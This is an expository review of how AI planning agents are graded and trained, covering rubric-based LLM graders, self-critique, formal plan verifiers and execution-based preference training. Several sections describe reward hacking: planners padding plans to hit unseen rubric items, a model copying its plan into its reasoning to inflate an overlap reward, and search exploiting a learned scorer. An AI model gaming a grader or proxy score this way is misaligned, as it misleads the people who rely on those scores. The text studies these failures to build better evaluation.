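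Jia and colleagues tell the grader to ignore the execution when it judges the initial plan, and warn it that mentioning any part of the execution means immediately failing its task. But the grader has to find the plan in the record of the whole run, so it still has access to the execution. A team that wants to score the plan alone should give the grader only the plan, the request and the list of tools.

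Human annotators had recorded 281 errors in 59 test runs of a web research agent, but only 14 of these concerned the quality of a plan. The grader caught 10 of the 14, but it also gave about 17 warnings that matched no plan error on the annotators' list. Some of those warnings may have been right, because Jia and colleagues found that the list was incomplete.

The Plan Quality grader was also the least consistent of the six they tested. When it graded the same runs five times, its agreement with itself was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 for the efficiency grader. An automated search produced a more detailed scoring guide, which raised the Plan Quality grader's agreement to 0.81. Its scores became more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, since a grader that always favored the longer plan would also be very consistent.

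A grader using a general scale should catch a plan that depends on a missing tool or leaves out half the request. Plan B has neither fault, and its steps are clear, detailed and feasible, so a grader with no other information about the bug could easily give it a 3.

### Rubrics written for one task

A rubric can be more demanding because its writer knows something about the task, but it is difficult to get thousands of rubrics. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had models extract rubrics for research plans from published papers, each of which describes a problem and how the researchers approached it.

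The method, developed at Meta, works as follows:

1. A model reads a paper and picks out up to three new ideas. For each one it writes a research goal, which describes the problem without giving away the solution. It also writes 15 rubric items and a summary of what the researchers did.
2. A second model cuts the 15 items to ten and keeps the best goal from each paper. For machine learning, this produced 6,872 goals for training.
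3. The planner, a version of the open model Qwen-3-30B, writes eight plans for each goal. It sees the goal but not the rubric.
4. A frozen copy of the same model, which doesn't change during training, grades the plans. It has the rubric and the summary of the original research. It first lists the plan's weaknesses, then goes through the rubric item by item.
5. The share of items satisfied becomes the plan reward. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, makes the planner more likely to write plans like those that scored above the average for their group of eight.

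The grader applies seven guidelines to each item. The relevant part of the plan must meet everything in the item, explain specifically how, have no overlooked flaws, justify its approach, avoid needless cost or effort, raise no ethical problems and be consistent with the rest of the plan. If it violates even one guideline, the plan gets no credit for that item.

A model can usefully grade plans even when they are as good as its own, because the rubric and the summary work like an answer key. Checking whether a plan includes a particular safeguard is easier than thinking of the safeguard. If the planner could see the rubric, it could work through it item by item.

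#### Grading one plan

One of the goals was to design a system that automatically improves the documentation of software tools, so that language models can use the tools better. Before any training, the planner proposed to record how models use each tool and look for differences between the documentation and what actually happens. A model would then draft corrections, which the system would test before publishing.

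Goel and colleagues print the grades that several models gave this plan. These are from Claude-4-Sonnet:

| Rubric item, shortened | Guidelines violated | Counts? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs without manual work | None | Yes |
| Keeps updating the documentation from feedback | None | Yes |
| Addresses inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate documentation | None | Yes |
| Handles many tools without much more computing | Detail, flaws, justification, cost | No |
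| Keeps up as the tools change | None | Yes |
| Learns by trial and error, as people do | Completeness, detail, flaws, justification | No |
| Explores a wide variety of uses | Completeness, detail, flaws, justification | No |
| Stops revising when successive versions agree | Completeness, detail, flaws, justification | No |
| Handles complex parameters and sources of error | Completeness, detail, flaws | No |
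| Works with different language models | Completeness, detail, flaws, justification | No |

The plan satisfies four of the ten items, so its score is 0.4. The all-or-nothing rule makes this much lower than the share of individual checks the plan passed, which was 47 of 70, or 67%.

The first five items cover requirements stated in the goal, and the plan met four of them. The planner had to come up with the other five itself, and the plan met none of them. One of these, working with different language models, is probably necessary for any good plan. Another, trial and error, looks more like a choice the original researchers made, and a plan that solved the problem another way would lose the point for that item.

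GPT-5-Thinking credited the same plan with only two of the ten items. It rejected even the first item, because the plan supposedly needs no human annotation but relies on a classifier trained on human-annotated edits. Claude-4-Sonnet missed this contradiction in the plan's text.

#### What the experts thought

To test the trained planner, Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning experts. For each of 100 goals, three experts compared the trained and untrained models' plans, at 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in all. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the untrained model's.

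All three experts agreed on only 33 of the goals, and on 31 of those they preferred the trained model's plan. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring that model's plan on every goal, the result would be similar, with about 34 unanimous decisions for it and 3 against. The votes are therefore good evidence that training helped on average, but weak evidence about which of two particular plans is better.

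The improvement was also uneven:

| Question put to the experts | Trained model's plan preferred |
| --- | --- |
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73% |
| Which proposes the more thorough investigation? | 73% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 44% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36% |

Nobody carried out any of these plans. The 73% for research outcomes is a prediction by people who had read them, and it was not tested against actual results.

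The experts also judged 84% of the rubric items at least probably necessary for a good plan, which leaves one or two doubtful items in a typical rubric of ten.

For other fields, Goel and colleagues used three models as graders. After training, plans satisfied 12% to 22% more rubric items across machine learning, medicine and a mix of recent preprints, a gain of about three to six percentage points in the share satisfied. In machine learning, that share rose from about 26% to 31%.

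These percentages depend heavily on who did the grading. The experts, who were more lenient than the model graders, judged that the untrained model's plans satisfied 74% of the items and the trained model's plans 80%. The model graders also differed from each other, with Gemini 2.5 Pro giving the trained planner 41% in machine learning and GPT-5-Thinking giving it 23%.

A rubric can also undervalue a plan that is known to have worked. In a test with a smaller planner, summaries of the original research satisfied 24% of the rubric's items, while the trained planner's untested plans satisfied 30%. Goel and colleagues reasonably explain that the model that wrote the summaries left out important details, but this means that the score depends heavily on how fully a plan is written down.

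Still, adding task-specific items to general criteria seems to help. In 63% of comparisons, model graders that saw no rubric preferred plans from the smaller planner trained with both the task-specific items and the seven general guidelines to plans from one trained on the guidelines alone.

#### Why the plans grew longer

In early experiments, the plans became much longer as training went on. Goel and colleagues say this happened because a longer plan is likely to address more of the rubric and because model graders tend to favor longer answers.

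Suppose each item a plan addresses has a 50% chance of counting. A plan that addresses four of the ten items will score 0.2 on average, and one that addresses eight will score 0.4. The planner can't see the rubric, so its best strategy is to mention anything that might be on it. The guideline against needless cost does little to prevent this. The grader applies it only to the parts of the plan that relate to a rubric item, so a pointless section that relates to none of them doesn't lower the score.

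Goel and colleagues therefore limited the final plan to 750 words:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{items satisfied}}{\text{items in the rubric}} - \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the plan is too long or in the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A plan that is too long can't score above 0, even if it satisfies every item. The planner can still reason at length before it writes the plan.

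The limit makes the planner choose what to include, but doesn't stop it from packing more into the same space. The experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that this happened. The problem also got worse with more training. After about 120 steps, the frozen copy's grades kept rising, but those from Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger model not used in the training, stopped rising. By then the plans contained superfluous details that may have earned undeserved marks from the weaker grader. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100 instead.

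This is a good reason to have a second grader that is not used in training. Checking some of the plans against executed runs, where possible, would be safer still.

### Ranking two plans

Graders often find it easier to pick the better of two plans than to score each one. But a model's choices may not match its own rubric scores. On medical goals, Claude-4-Sonnet gave the trained model's plans higher scores on average when it used a rubric, but preferred them in only 29% of comparisons without one.

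Goel and colleagues also compared three models' rankings with the majority preferences of the machine learning experts. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 74% and Claude-4-Sonnet 50%. Since the experts usually favored the trained planner, a grader could reach high agreement by always choosing it. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.08 for Claude. Claude's low agreement is a concern because Goel and colleagues had used its rubric grades to decide when to stop training.

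Ranking two plans can show that one is more thorough or that only one meets a requirement, but not that both share a mistake. If the grader can't check plan B's assumption, it may well choose B for the same reason people did.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark in which a grader chooses between two whole trajectories, including the tool calls and their results. It contains no unexecuted plans, so it doesn't test how well graders judge plans before execution. The best grader averaged 70%, where guessing would give 50%. On the longest inputs, over 32,000 tokens, several graders did worse than chance.

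Two of the common mistakes are also relevant to plans. Graders rewarded agents for unnecessary tool calls, much as plan graders reward length. Weaker graders also preferred an agent that had completed the original plan to one that had adapted when the user later changed their mind. To keep order from affecting the result, Wang and colleagues showed the model judges each pair in both orders. Anyone who uses a model to rank plans can easily do the same.

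### Critique and revision

A written critique can tell the planner what to change, and the same model can be both planner and critic. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), one model wrote a plan and then looked for mistakes in it. If it found any, it tried again with the failed plan and the critique in its context. It stopped when it judged the plan correct or reached a limit on the number of rounds.

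The Google DeepMind researchers tested this on problems such as Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time into a required arrangement. With three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 68% to 89.5%. Critique helped less where the model was a poor planner to begin with, and on a hard set of delivery problems the success rate rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%.

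Earlier research had been discouraging. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which GPT-4 had to color the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same color. GPT-4 did worse when it criticized its own answers. It failed to recognize correct colorings it had produced, so it replaced some of them with wrong ones.

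The formula for human reviewers helps to explain why the results differ. If the planner keeps writing new drafts until the critic approves one, the same formula gives the chance that the final plan is correct. Here $q$ is the share of drafts that are correct, and $s$ and $f$ are the shares of correct and faulty drafts that the critic approves. If $s$ and $f$ are equal, the chance is $q$, the same as without a critic. If the critic approves faulty drafts more readily than correct ones, the final plan is less likely to be correct than a first draft. To get from 49.8% to 89.3%, a critic would have to approve correct drafts about eight times as often as faulty ones. This is a rough estimate for Gemini, since it ignores the limit on rounds and anything the planner learns from the critiques.

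Bohnet and colleagues got good critiques by giving the model the complete rules of the puzzle and having it go through the plan one action at a time, checking that each action was possible and then working out the new positions of the blocks. When the model wrote five critiques and took a majority vote, it did almost as well as with a perfect checker.

Fixing a calendar program has no such rules. A critic could usefully point out that plan B gives no evidence that the display code is at fault. But it couldn't tell from the plan alone whether this was true, and it might raise the same objection to a correct assumption.

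### Formal checks

When a task has complete rules, a program can apply them more reliably than a language model. VAL, a standard program for this, needs a formal description of the starting situation, the goal and every available action. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards. VAL simulates the plan, updating the situation after each action, and rejects it if a precondition is false or if the goal isn't met at the end.

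*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) gives an example with three blocks. Block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to get B onto C. This takes two actions, picking up B and then stacking it on C. The language model Gemma 4 26B instead started by picking up a block that wasn't on the table. The "pick up" action requires the block to be on the table (taking one block off another is a different action), so the plan validator VAL rejected the plan at the first step.

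This was typical of their experiments, in which 58.3% of the invalid plans broke a rule with the first action. A person might well overlook such a mistake, because "pick up block C" looks sensible.

VAL would also accept a plan that lifts C off A, puts it back, and only then moves B. That plan is valid but twice as long as it needs to be. Armony and colleagues object that pass-or-fail checks treat all invalid plans alike, whether nearly right or hopeless. One of their alternatives is to measure how much of a plan could be carried out before the first violation.

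#### The case for outside verifiers

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models should propose plans and that sound verifiers should decide whether to accept them. A sound verifier never approves an invalid plan ($f$ is zero), however bad the model is at planning. A weak model will need more attempts, or fail to find a valid plan at all.

In the LLM-Modulo proposal, a language model writes a candidate plan and translates it into whatever form each checker requires. Hard critics, such as VAL, test whether the plan would work. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge matters such as style and the user's preferences. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model tries again until its plan passes at least all the hard critics. People help write the rules once for each kind of task and help clarify each request, so they don't have to review every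 draft.

With VAL as the critic, the success rate reached 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% on delivery problems. It was only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with misleading action names, because the model rarely proposed a workable plan. In a travel-planning test, with critics for things like the budget, the approach did about six times as well as the baselines. The best earlier method had a success rate of 0.7% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a sixfold improvement on that would still be only about 4%.

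Later results weaken their claims about what models can't do. They reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. In the tests by Bohnet and colleagues, before any critique, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved about half of the simpler Blocksworld problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about two thirds. Both then improved by checking their own work, though a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, did not improve in Blocksworld. The argument for sound verifiers doesn't depend on how well models plan, because even a very good model critic approves some faulty plans.

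#### Tasks without a formal model

The main objection is that most real tasks have no complete set of rules to check against. Bohnet and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume a perfect checker for most planning tasks of interest. Goel and colleagues make a similar point about medical research, where nobody can build a simulation accurate enough to test a plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues reply that language models can help write the rules, with experts correcting them, and that partial checks are still worthwhile. They compare partial checks to NASA's mission planning, in which each specialist can say only that they have no objection from their own point of view. But a verifier checks plans only against its rules, so if the formal description leaves out a fact about the world, VAL can approve a plan that fails because of that fact.

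The lack of rules also makes model critics harder to assess. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that people more easily mistake a language model for as good a critic as any when nobody can write a sound verifier. Researchers can count the faulty plans a critic approves in Blocksworld, but for a research plan or an essay they can usually only compare the critic's judgment with someone else's.

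In ordinary software work, partial checks take little effort. A script could confirm that the eleven files in plan B exist, that the agent has permission to change them, and that the name of the proposed function isn't already in use. Plan B might pass all of these checks, but someone would still have to run the program to find out whether the display code causes the wrong date.

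## Training planners on the results of executed plans

If someone has to run the program to find out whether plan B is right about the display code, the most direct way to score the plan is to have an agent carry it out. A confident tone or a long list of files then raises the score only if it helps the agent. *MPO* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for scoring plans by execution: the preferences of people or models who judge a plan by reading it may not match what helps the agent that has to use it.

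Each score takes several runs, so most of this research uses simulated tasks, which finish quickly and have results that a program can check.

### From runs to preferences

The basic method has four steps:

1. The planner writes several plans for the same task.
2. The executor attempts the task $K$ times with each plan in its prompt.
3. The simulation gives each run a reward $r$, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average for each plan is
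$$Q(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i$$
4. A plan with a higher average becomes the "preferred" plan of a pair, and one with a lower average becomes the "rejected" plan.

$Q(p)$ is a Monte Carlo estimate, one based on random samples. With more runs it approaches the plan value $V_E(p)$, but only for the executor $E$ that did the runs.

Xiong and colleagues had their planner write five plans per task and ran each plan five times. They paired the best plan with the worst and skipped any task on which all five plans scored the same. This takes 25 runs per task, or about 120,000 runs if they used every training task in their two simulations.

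The pairs then go into direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to train language models on human preferences. Earlier methods trained a separate model to predict those preferences, then used reinforcement learning to raise its scores. DPO adjusts the planner directly. Write $p^+$ for the preferred plan, $p^-$ for the rejected one, $\pi_\theta(p \mid x)$ for the probability that the planner writes plan $p$ for task $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid x)$ for the same probability in a frozen copy from before the training. DPO minimizes

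$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(p^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(p^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The planner and the frozen copy start out identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of plan A and halves that of plan B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Xiong and colleagues used, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times \log 4 = 0.14$ and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the planner still puts in the wrong order, compared with the frozen copy, have the most influence on the next update. A larger $\beta$ keeps the planner closer to the frozen copy.

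The loss doesn't depend on how much better the preferred plan was. A pair in which one plan succeeded in all five runs and the other in none counts the same as a pair in which one succeeded in three and the other in two. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar loss, and its executor is a separate agent trained by reinforcement learning.

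### Learning how much detail to write

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, trained a planner, AdaPlan-H, that also decides how detailed its plan should be. It writes up to three versions of each plan, from coarse to fine. For the task of putting an apple on a side table, the coarsest version has three steps: find the apple, take it, and put it on the table. The middle version adds likely places to look. The finest has ten steps and gives a search order that starts with the fridge. The executor sees every version the planner wrote.

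The training began with imitation. GPT-4o could see a correct run of each task and wrote five plans for it, with three versions each. Tan and colleagues cut each plan off after one, two or three versions, which gave them 15 candidates per task. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, carried out every candidate $K$ times, though they don't report the value of $K$. They kept the candidate with the highest average reward, preferring fewer versions, and trained the planner, also a Llama-3.1-8B, to reproduce it.

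They then applied DPO to two kinds of pairs. "Level" pairs contained the best candidate and one with a different number of versions, to teach the planner how much detail a task needs. For "quality" pairs, the planner wrote two plans with the same number of versions, and the executor's results determined which was better.

DPO can make a model's output longer, and the plans in a level pair differ in length. Tan and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

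$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(p^+ \mid x)\right]$$

The new term pushes up the probability of the preferred plan. DPO alone rewards only a wider gap between the two plans' probabilities, which can happen even if both plans become less likely.

They tested the planner on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. ALFWorld runs either succeed or fail, while ScienceWorld gives partial credit. The table shows the average reward, as a percentage, on tasks in settings that the planner had not seen in training:

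| Simulation | Executor | No plan | GPT-4o's plan | MPO | AdaPlan-H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 21 | 52 | 59 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 54 | 83 | 89 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-4o-mini | 40 | 39 | 78 | 83 |
| ScienceWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 44 | 55 | 55 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 38 | 44 | 44 |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 54 | 60 | 62 |

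The Qwen2.5-7B results on ALFWorld are a good argument for this kind of training. Although GPT-4o was much stronger than the executor, its plans cut the success rate from 75% to 54%, while those from the small trained planner raised it to 89%. The comparison somewhat favors the trained planners, which were trained on thousands of similar tasks, while GPT-4o had only a few examples in its prompt.

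Most of the improvement on ALFWorld came from imitation rather than from DPO on the preference pairs, although execution results had also determined which plans the planner imitated. With Llama-3.1-8B as the executor, success on ALFWorld tasks in familiar settings was 25% without a plan, 49% after imitation alone and 54% after DPO. The gain from DPO was about eight tasks out of 140, which could be chance. On ScienceWorld, the figures were 44%, 51% and 59%.

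DPO with quality pairs alone scored 49% on ALFWorld, the same as imitation, and 48% on ScienceWorld, worse than imitation. Quality pairs are the simplest case of learning from executed plans, so this result is disappointing. One possible reason for the low scores is that many of the labels were wrong.

### How many runs a label needs

In the calendar example, plan A succeeds in 60% of runs and plan B in 40%. The estimated difference, $Q(A) - Q(B)$, is 0.2 on average. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical estimate falls from that average, is

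$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6}{K}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48}{K}}$$

This is 0.31 at $K = 5$, which is larger than the difference, and 0.10 at $K = 50$. The next table shows the effect on the labels.

| Runs per plan | Standard deviation | A preferred | Tie | B preferred | Wrong labels, ignoring ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 63% | 20% | 17% | 21% |
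| 20 | 0.15 | 87% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 97% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

With five runs per plan, about one label in five wrongly favors B and trains the planner to write more plans like it. These random mistakes weaken the training but don't ruin it, because right labels still outnumber wrong ones by almost four to one and the planner learns from thousands of tasks. The mistakes do more harm when the plans are closer in value.

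Pairing the best of several plans with the worst can also produce labels that reflect only chance. Suppose a planner writes five equally good plans, each with a 50% chance of success on any run. After five runs of each, the highest success rate will typically be about 0.5 above the lowest, and all five will tie less than 1% of the time. This method would therefore almost always label one plan as better than another, usually by a wide margin, even though they are equally good.

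Xu, Shangguan and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Perception and Action*, deal with this by discarding pairs of plans when it's unclear which plan is better. Their planner is for agents that analyze satellite images, whose tools sometimes give wrong answers even when the agent uses them correctly. They run each plan several times and score the steps of each run, giving the early steps more weight. A pair goes into the training data only if the difference between the two plans' scores is statistically significant. They don't name the test or give the number of runs.

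The effect of such a filter depends on $K$. Suppose it used Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small counts, with the usual 5% threshold. At $K = 5$, plan A would need at least 5 successes to plan B's 1, or 4 to 0. Only about 5% of comparisons between A and B would pass, but the share of wrong labels among them would fall from 21% to about 3.5%. At $K = 50$, roughly half would pass, with almost no wrong labels. The filter leaves fewer wrong labels, but the team must still execute the runs it discards.

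Xu and colleagues ended up with 512 pairs. In half of them, the preferred plan came from a teacher model that had seen the correct run. They tested the planner on 46 tasks with a large executor, Qwen3-235B, which got 12 final answers right on its own. It got 14 right with an untrained planner, 14 with a planner trained by imitation, and 15 with the planner after DPO. The agent followed the experts' tool sequence more closely after DPO, but one more correct answer is very weak evidence that the filtered pairs improved results.

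### When the executor rescues a bad plan

More runs don't solve the problem of an executor that succeeds whatever the plan says. Suppose a stronger agent notices that plan B is wrong and fixes the real fault anyway. It might succeed in 96% of runs with plan A and 94% with plan B. Plan B then gets a high reward because of the executor's skill, and the plans differ by only two percentage points. Bringing the standard deviation down to half the difference took 48 runs per plan in the original example, and would take about 950 here.

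Tan and colleagues recommend using the same executor to label the training plans and to carry out the final ones, which makes sense because a plan's value depends on its executor. When they switched the labeling executor from Llama to Qwen2.5-7B, the plans helped Qwen more on new ScienceWorld tasks (52% against 44%) but less on new ALFWorld tasks (77% against 89%). Qwen already succeeds on about three quarters of those ALFWorld tasks without a plan, so its runs may not separate good plans from bad ones very well, which may explain the lower result.

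Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, try to reward only what the plan adds. They run the executor once with the plan and once without it. For an executor $E$, the reward is

$$R_E(p) = \begin{cases} (1+\alpha)^{\,n-m} & \text{if the run with the plan scores higher} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the number of actions with the plan, $n$ is the number without it, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. A plan that turns a failure into a success gets a reward of 1 if both runs are equally long, and more if the successful run is shorter.

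They call this the executor capability gain reward, and add it up over two executors:

$$R(p) = R_{\text{expert}}(p) + R_{\text{novice}}(p)$$

The novice is Llama-3.1-8B, and the expert is the same model after reinforcement learning on these tasks. Because they share an architecture and initial training, differences between them should mostly reflect skill at the task. The planner is first trained to imitate a stronger model's plans, excluding any that made either executor do worse. It is then trained by reinforcement learning on groups of eight plans per task, as in Goel and colleagues' method.

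The planner, called EAGLET, raised the reward of every executor in the main comparison, though stronger executors gained less. Averaged over ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a shopping simulation, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose from 39.5 to 59.4 out of 100, GPT-4.1's from 75.5 to 82.2 and GPT-5's from 84.5 to 88.1. GPT-5's average number of actions also fell from 11.4 to 9.4 on the two simulations where actions were counted.

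In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a hot cup in a cabinet. Without a plan, GPT-4.1 heated a mug instead, put it away and then kept declaring the task complete until it reached the limit of 30 actions. The plan from Xiong and colleagues' planner relied on there being a cup in the fridge, and the agent failed with that plan too. EAGLET's plan was to search for a suitable cup first, and the agent finished in 16 actions.

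Si and colleagues also trained planners with other rewards and tested them on ALFWorld with GPT-4.1 as the executor:

| Training reward | Average reward on ALFWorld |
| --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 79.6 |
| Gain for the expert only | 80.0 |
| Novice's success, without subtracting a baseline | 81.5 |
| Gain for the novice only | 82.7 |
| Gain for both | 84.0 |

Training with the expert alone barely improved the planner. This would be expected if the expert usually succeeds without help, because a plan can't improve on a success and so scores 0. Using the gain for both executors did 2.5 points better than using the novice's plain success rate. That is about seven tasks out of 274, so the advantage is plausible but small.

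The gain reward fixes less than it seems to, because this kind of training uses only the differences within a group of eight plans. Suppose the task either succeeds or fails, and all eight plans are compared with the same run without a plan. If that baseline run succeeded, all eight plans get 0 from that executor. If it failed, the plans that succeed beat the ones that fail, as they would without a baseline. Apart from the bonus for shorter runs, the main effect is to ignore tasks that the executor can already do, which is useful because an occasional failure on those tasks is often due to chance rather than the plan.

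Three problems remain. A plan that makes a capable executor fail gets the same 0 as a harmless one, so the planner isn't penalized for it during reinforcement learning. Each gain is also measured from a single pair of runs. If an executor succeeds half the time with or without a plan, a useless plan will appear to help in a quarter of cases. And the bonus for short runs can be very large. If a plan turned a failed run of 30 actions into a success in 16, as in the cup example, its reward would be $1.2^{14}$, or about 12.8. A plan that let both executors succeed where they had failed, but in 29 actions each, would get only 2.4. In practice, the bonus shortened GPT-4.1's runs on ALFWorld by about one action and barely changed its success rate.

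### Cheaper rewards

Teams can avoid running the agent in training if they already have a correct plan for each task. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, train a planner that chooses a tool for each step, and compare its choices with a reference plan, position by position. If the reference has $m$ steps, each match adds $1/m$ to the reward:

$$R(p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\text{tool}_i = \text{tool}_i^*]$$

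where $\text{tool}_i^*$ is the reference tool at step $i$, and a missing step counts as a mismatch.

On ToolHop, a set of questions that take about four tool calls each, the system answered 56.5% correctly, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. When the matching reward was replaced with one for final success alone, accuracy fell to 23.4%. A planner that rarely succeeds learns little from final success alone, while partial matches identify which steps were right. Execution is therefore not always the better training signal, at least when most tasks have one correct chain of tools.

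Debugging has no such chain. Suppose the reference for the calendar bug is to search the code, edit a file and run a test. Plan A starts with an extra test to reproduce the bug:

| Position | Reference | Plan A | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Search the code | Run a test | Search the code |
| 2 | Edit a file | Search the code | Edit a file |
| 3 | Run a test | Edit a file | Run a test |
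| 4 | | Run a test | |
| Reward | | 0 | 1 |

Plan A contains the whole reference sequence, but it gets no reward because every step is one place late. Plan B gets the full reward even though it searches and edits the wrong code, because the reward does not depend on what the agent is supposed to do with each tool.

Wang and colleagues say the reward penalizes plans that are too long, but extra steps at the end add zero to the reward instead of lowering it. A plan that matches the reference and then repeats a payment would still get a reward of 1. The TV repair plan in He and colleagues' experiment had a needless last step of this kind.

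Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, need no reference plan. Their agent splits a question into smaller questions before searching for the answers, then writes down some reasoning before each search. The plan reward measures how many words each planned question shares with the reasoning at that step, using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in the question} + \text{words in the reasoning}}$$

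An average above 0.25 gives the full reward of 1. The plan reward applies only when the agent's final answer has no words in common with the correct one, so it can't outweigh a right answer.

The plan reward helped somewhat. Removing it lowered accuracy on questions that required several searches from 37.0% to 35.3% for one model and from 36.9% to 34.4% for another. Without the threshold, the reward kept rising with the overlap, and the model learned to copy its plan into its reasoning. Training then collapsed after about 90 steps.

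Even with the threshold, the agreement score can reward an agent for persisting in a mistake. Suppose plan B wrongly assumes that the display code causes a bug, and one of its steps is "find where the display code changes the date". An agent that writes "I should find where the display code changes the date" scores 0.89, above the threshold. Another agent notices the real problem and writes "These dates are already wrong before reaching this function, so look upstream", which shares no words with the step and scores 0. If both agents then fail to fix the bug, only the first gets credit. The reward measures a form of plan adherence, which is useful only to the extent that the plan is right.

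### Over-optimizing a plan score

The copied plans are an example of over-optimization. A score may track quality well on ordinary plans, but a planner that trains against it, or searches for high scores, will also find plans that score well for the wrong reasons. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured this with simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm has to open a drawer, which a controller that imitates demonstrations can already do. At each moment, the planner generates 256 variations on what the controller would do next, and a learned scorer rates them. The planner then takes a weighted average of the variations and performs the first action of the result. The weights are nearly equal in "gentle" search, while the top-scoring variations get nearly all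 the weight in "hard" search.

To train the scorer, one of the researchers compared 300 pairs of short clips without knowing which clip in each pair had the higher true return (the simulation's measure of success). The scorer's choices matched the human choices on 97% of the pairs it had not trained on.

| Method | True return | Drawer opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller alone | 898 | 10 of 10 |
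| Gentle search, learned scorer | 851 | 20 of 20 |
| Hard search, learned scorer | 216 | 0 of 20 |
| Hard search, perfect scorer | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |

Intensive search works very well with a perfect scorer, so the problem is the learned scorer. With the scorer trained on human labels, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

The 97% accuracy didn't prevent this because the person had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call, and those close cases matter most when the planner has to choose among many similar options. With a scorer trained only on the remaining pairs, all in the true order, the planner never opened the drawer in hard search. Keeping only statistically clear pairs, as Xu and colleagues did, may have this drawback, although they used the pairs to train a planner directly and not a scorer.

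Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on how much a planner can trust its scores:

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \text{predicted gain} - \sigma_e\, s$$

Here $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the scorer's errors across the options, and $s$ measures how strongly the planner favors some options over others. The value of $s$ is 0 if the planner weights all options equally and $\sqrt{N-1}$ if it picks the single best of $N$, which is about 16 for 256 options. The predicted gain grows much more slowly with $N$. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 256 is only about three standard deviations above the average. In the worst case, therefore, a larger search is less trustworthy, even though the option it picks has a higher score.

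On a window-opening task, however, hard search with a learned scorer did better than no search. A larger set of 2,000 computer-generated labels made hard search safe on the drawer task, but not on a plate-sliding task.

The most effective remedy was to collect labels from the planner's own attempts. With 500 computer-generated labels, all from existing data, hard search opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs. When half the labels came from the planner's attempts, hard search opened it in 8 of 10 runs, and in all 10 when the planner also penalized options on which several scorers disagreed.

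Another remedy was to have a person check the scorer on 100 pairs of the planner's own options, and to search less if the scorer ranked them poorly. This was the safest method overall, but it worked less well when the person doing the check had also labeled the training data, because a person can't catch a scorer's mistake if they would make the same one. The drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs when that person did the check, and in 10 of 10 when the other researcher did.

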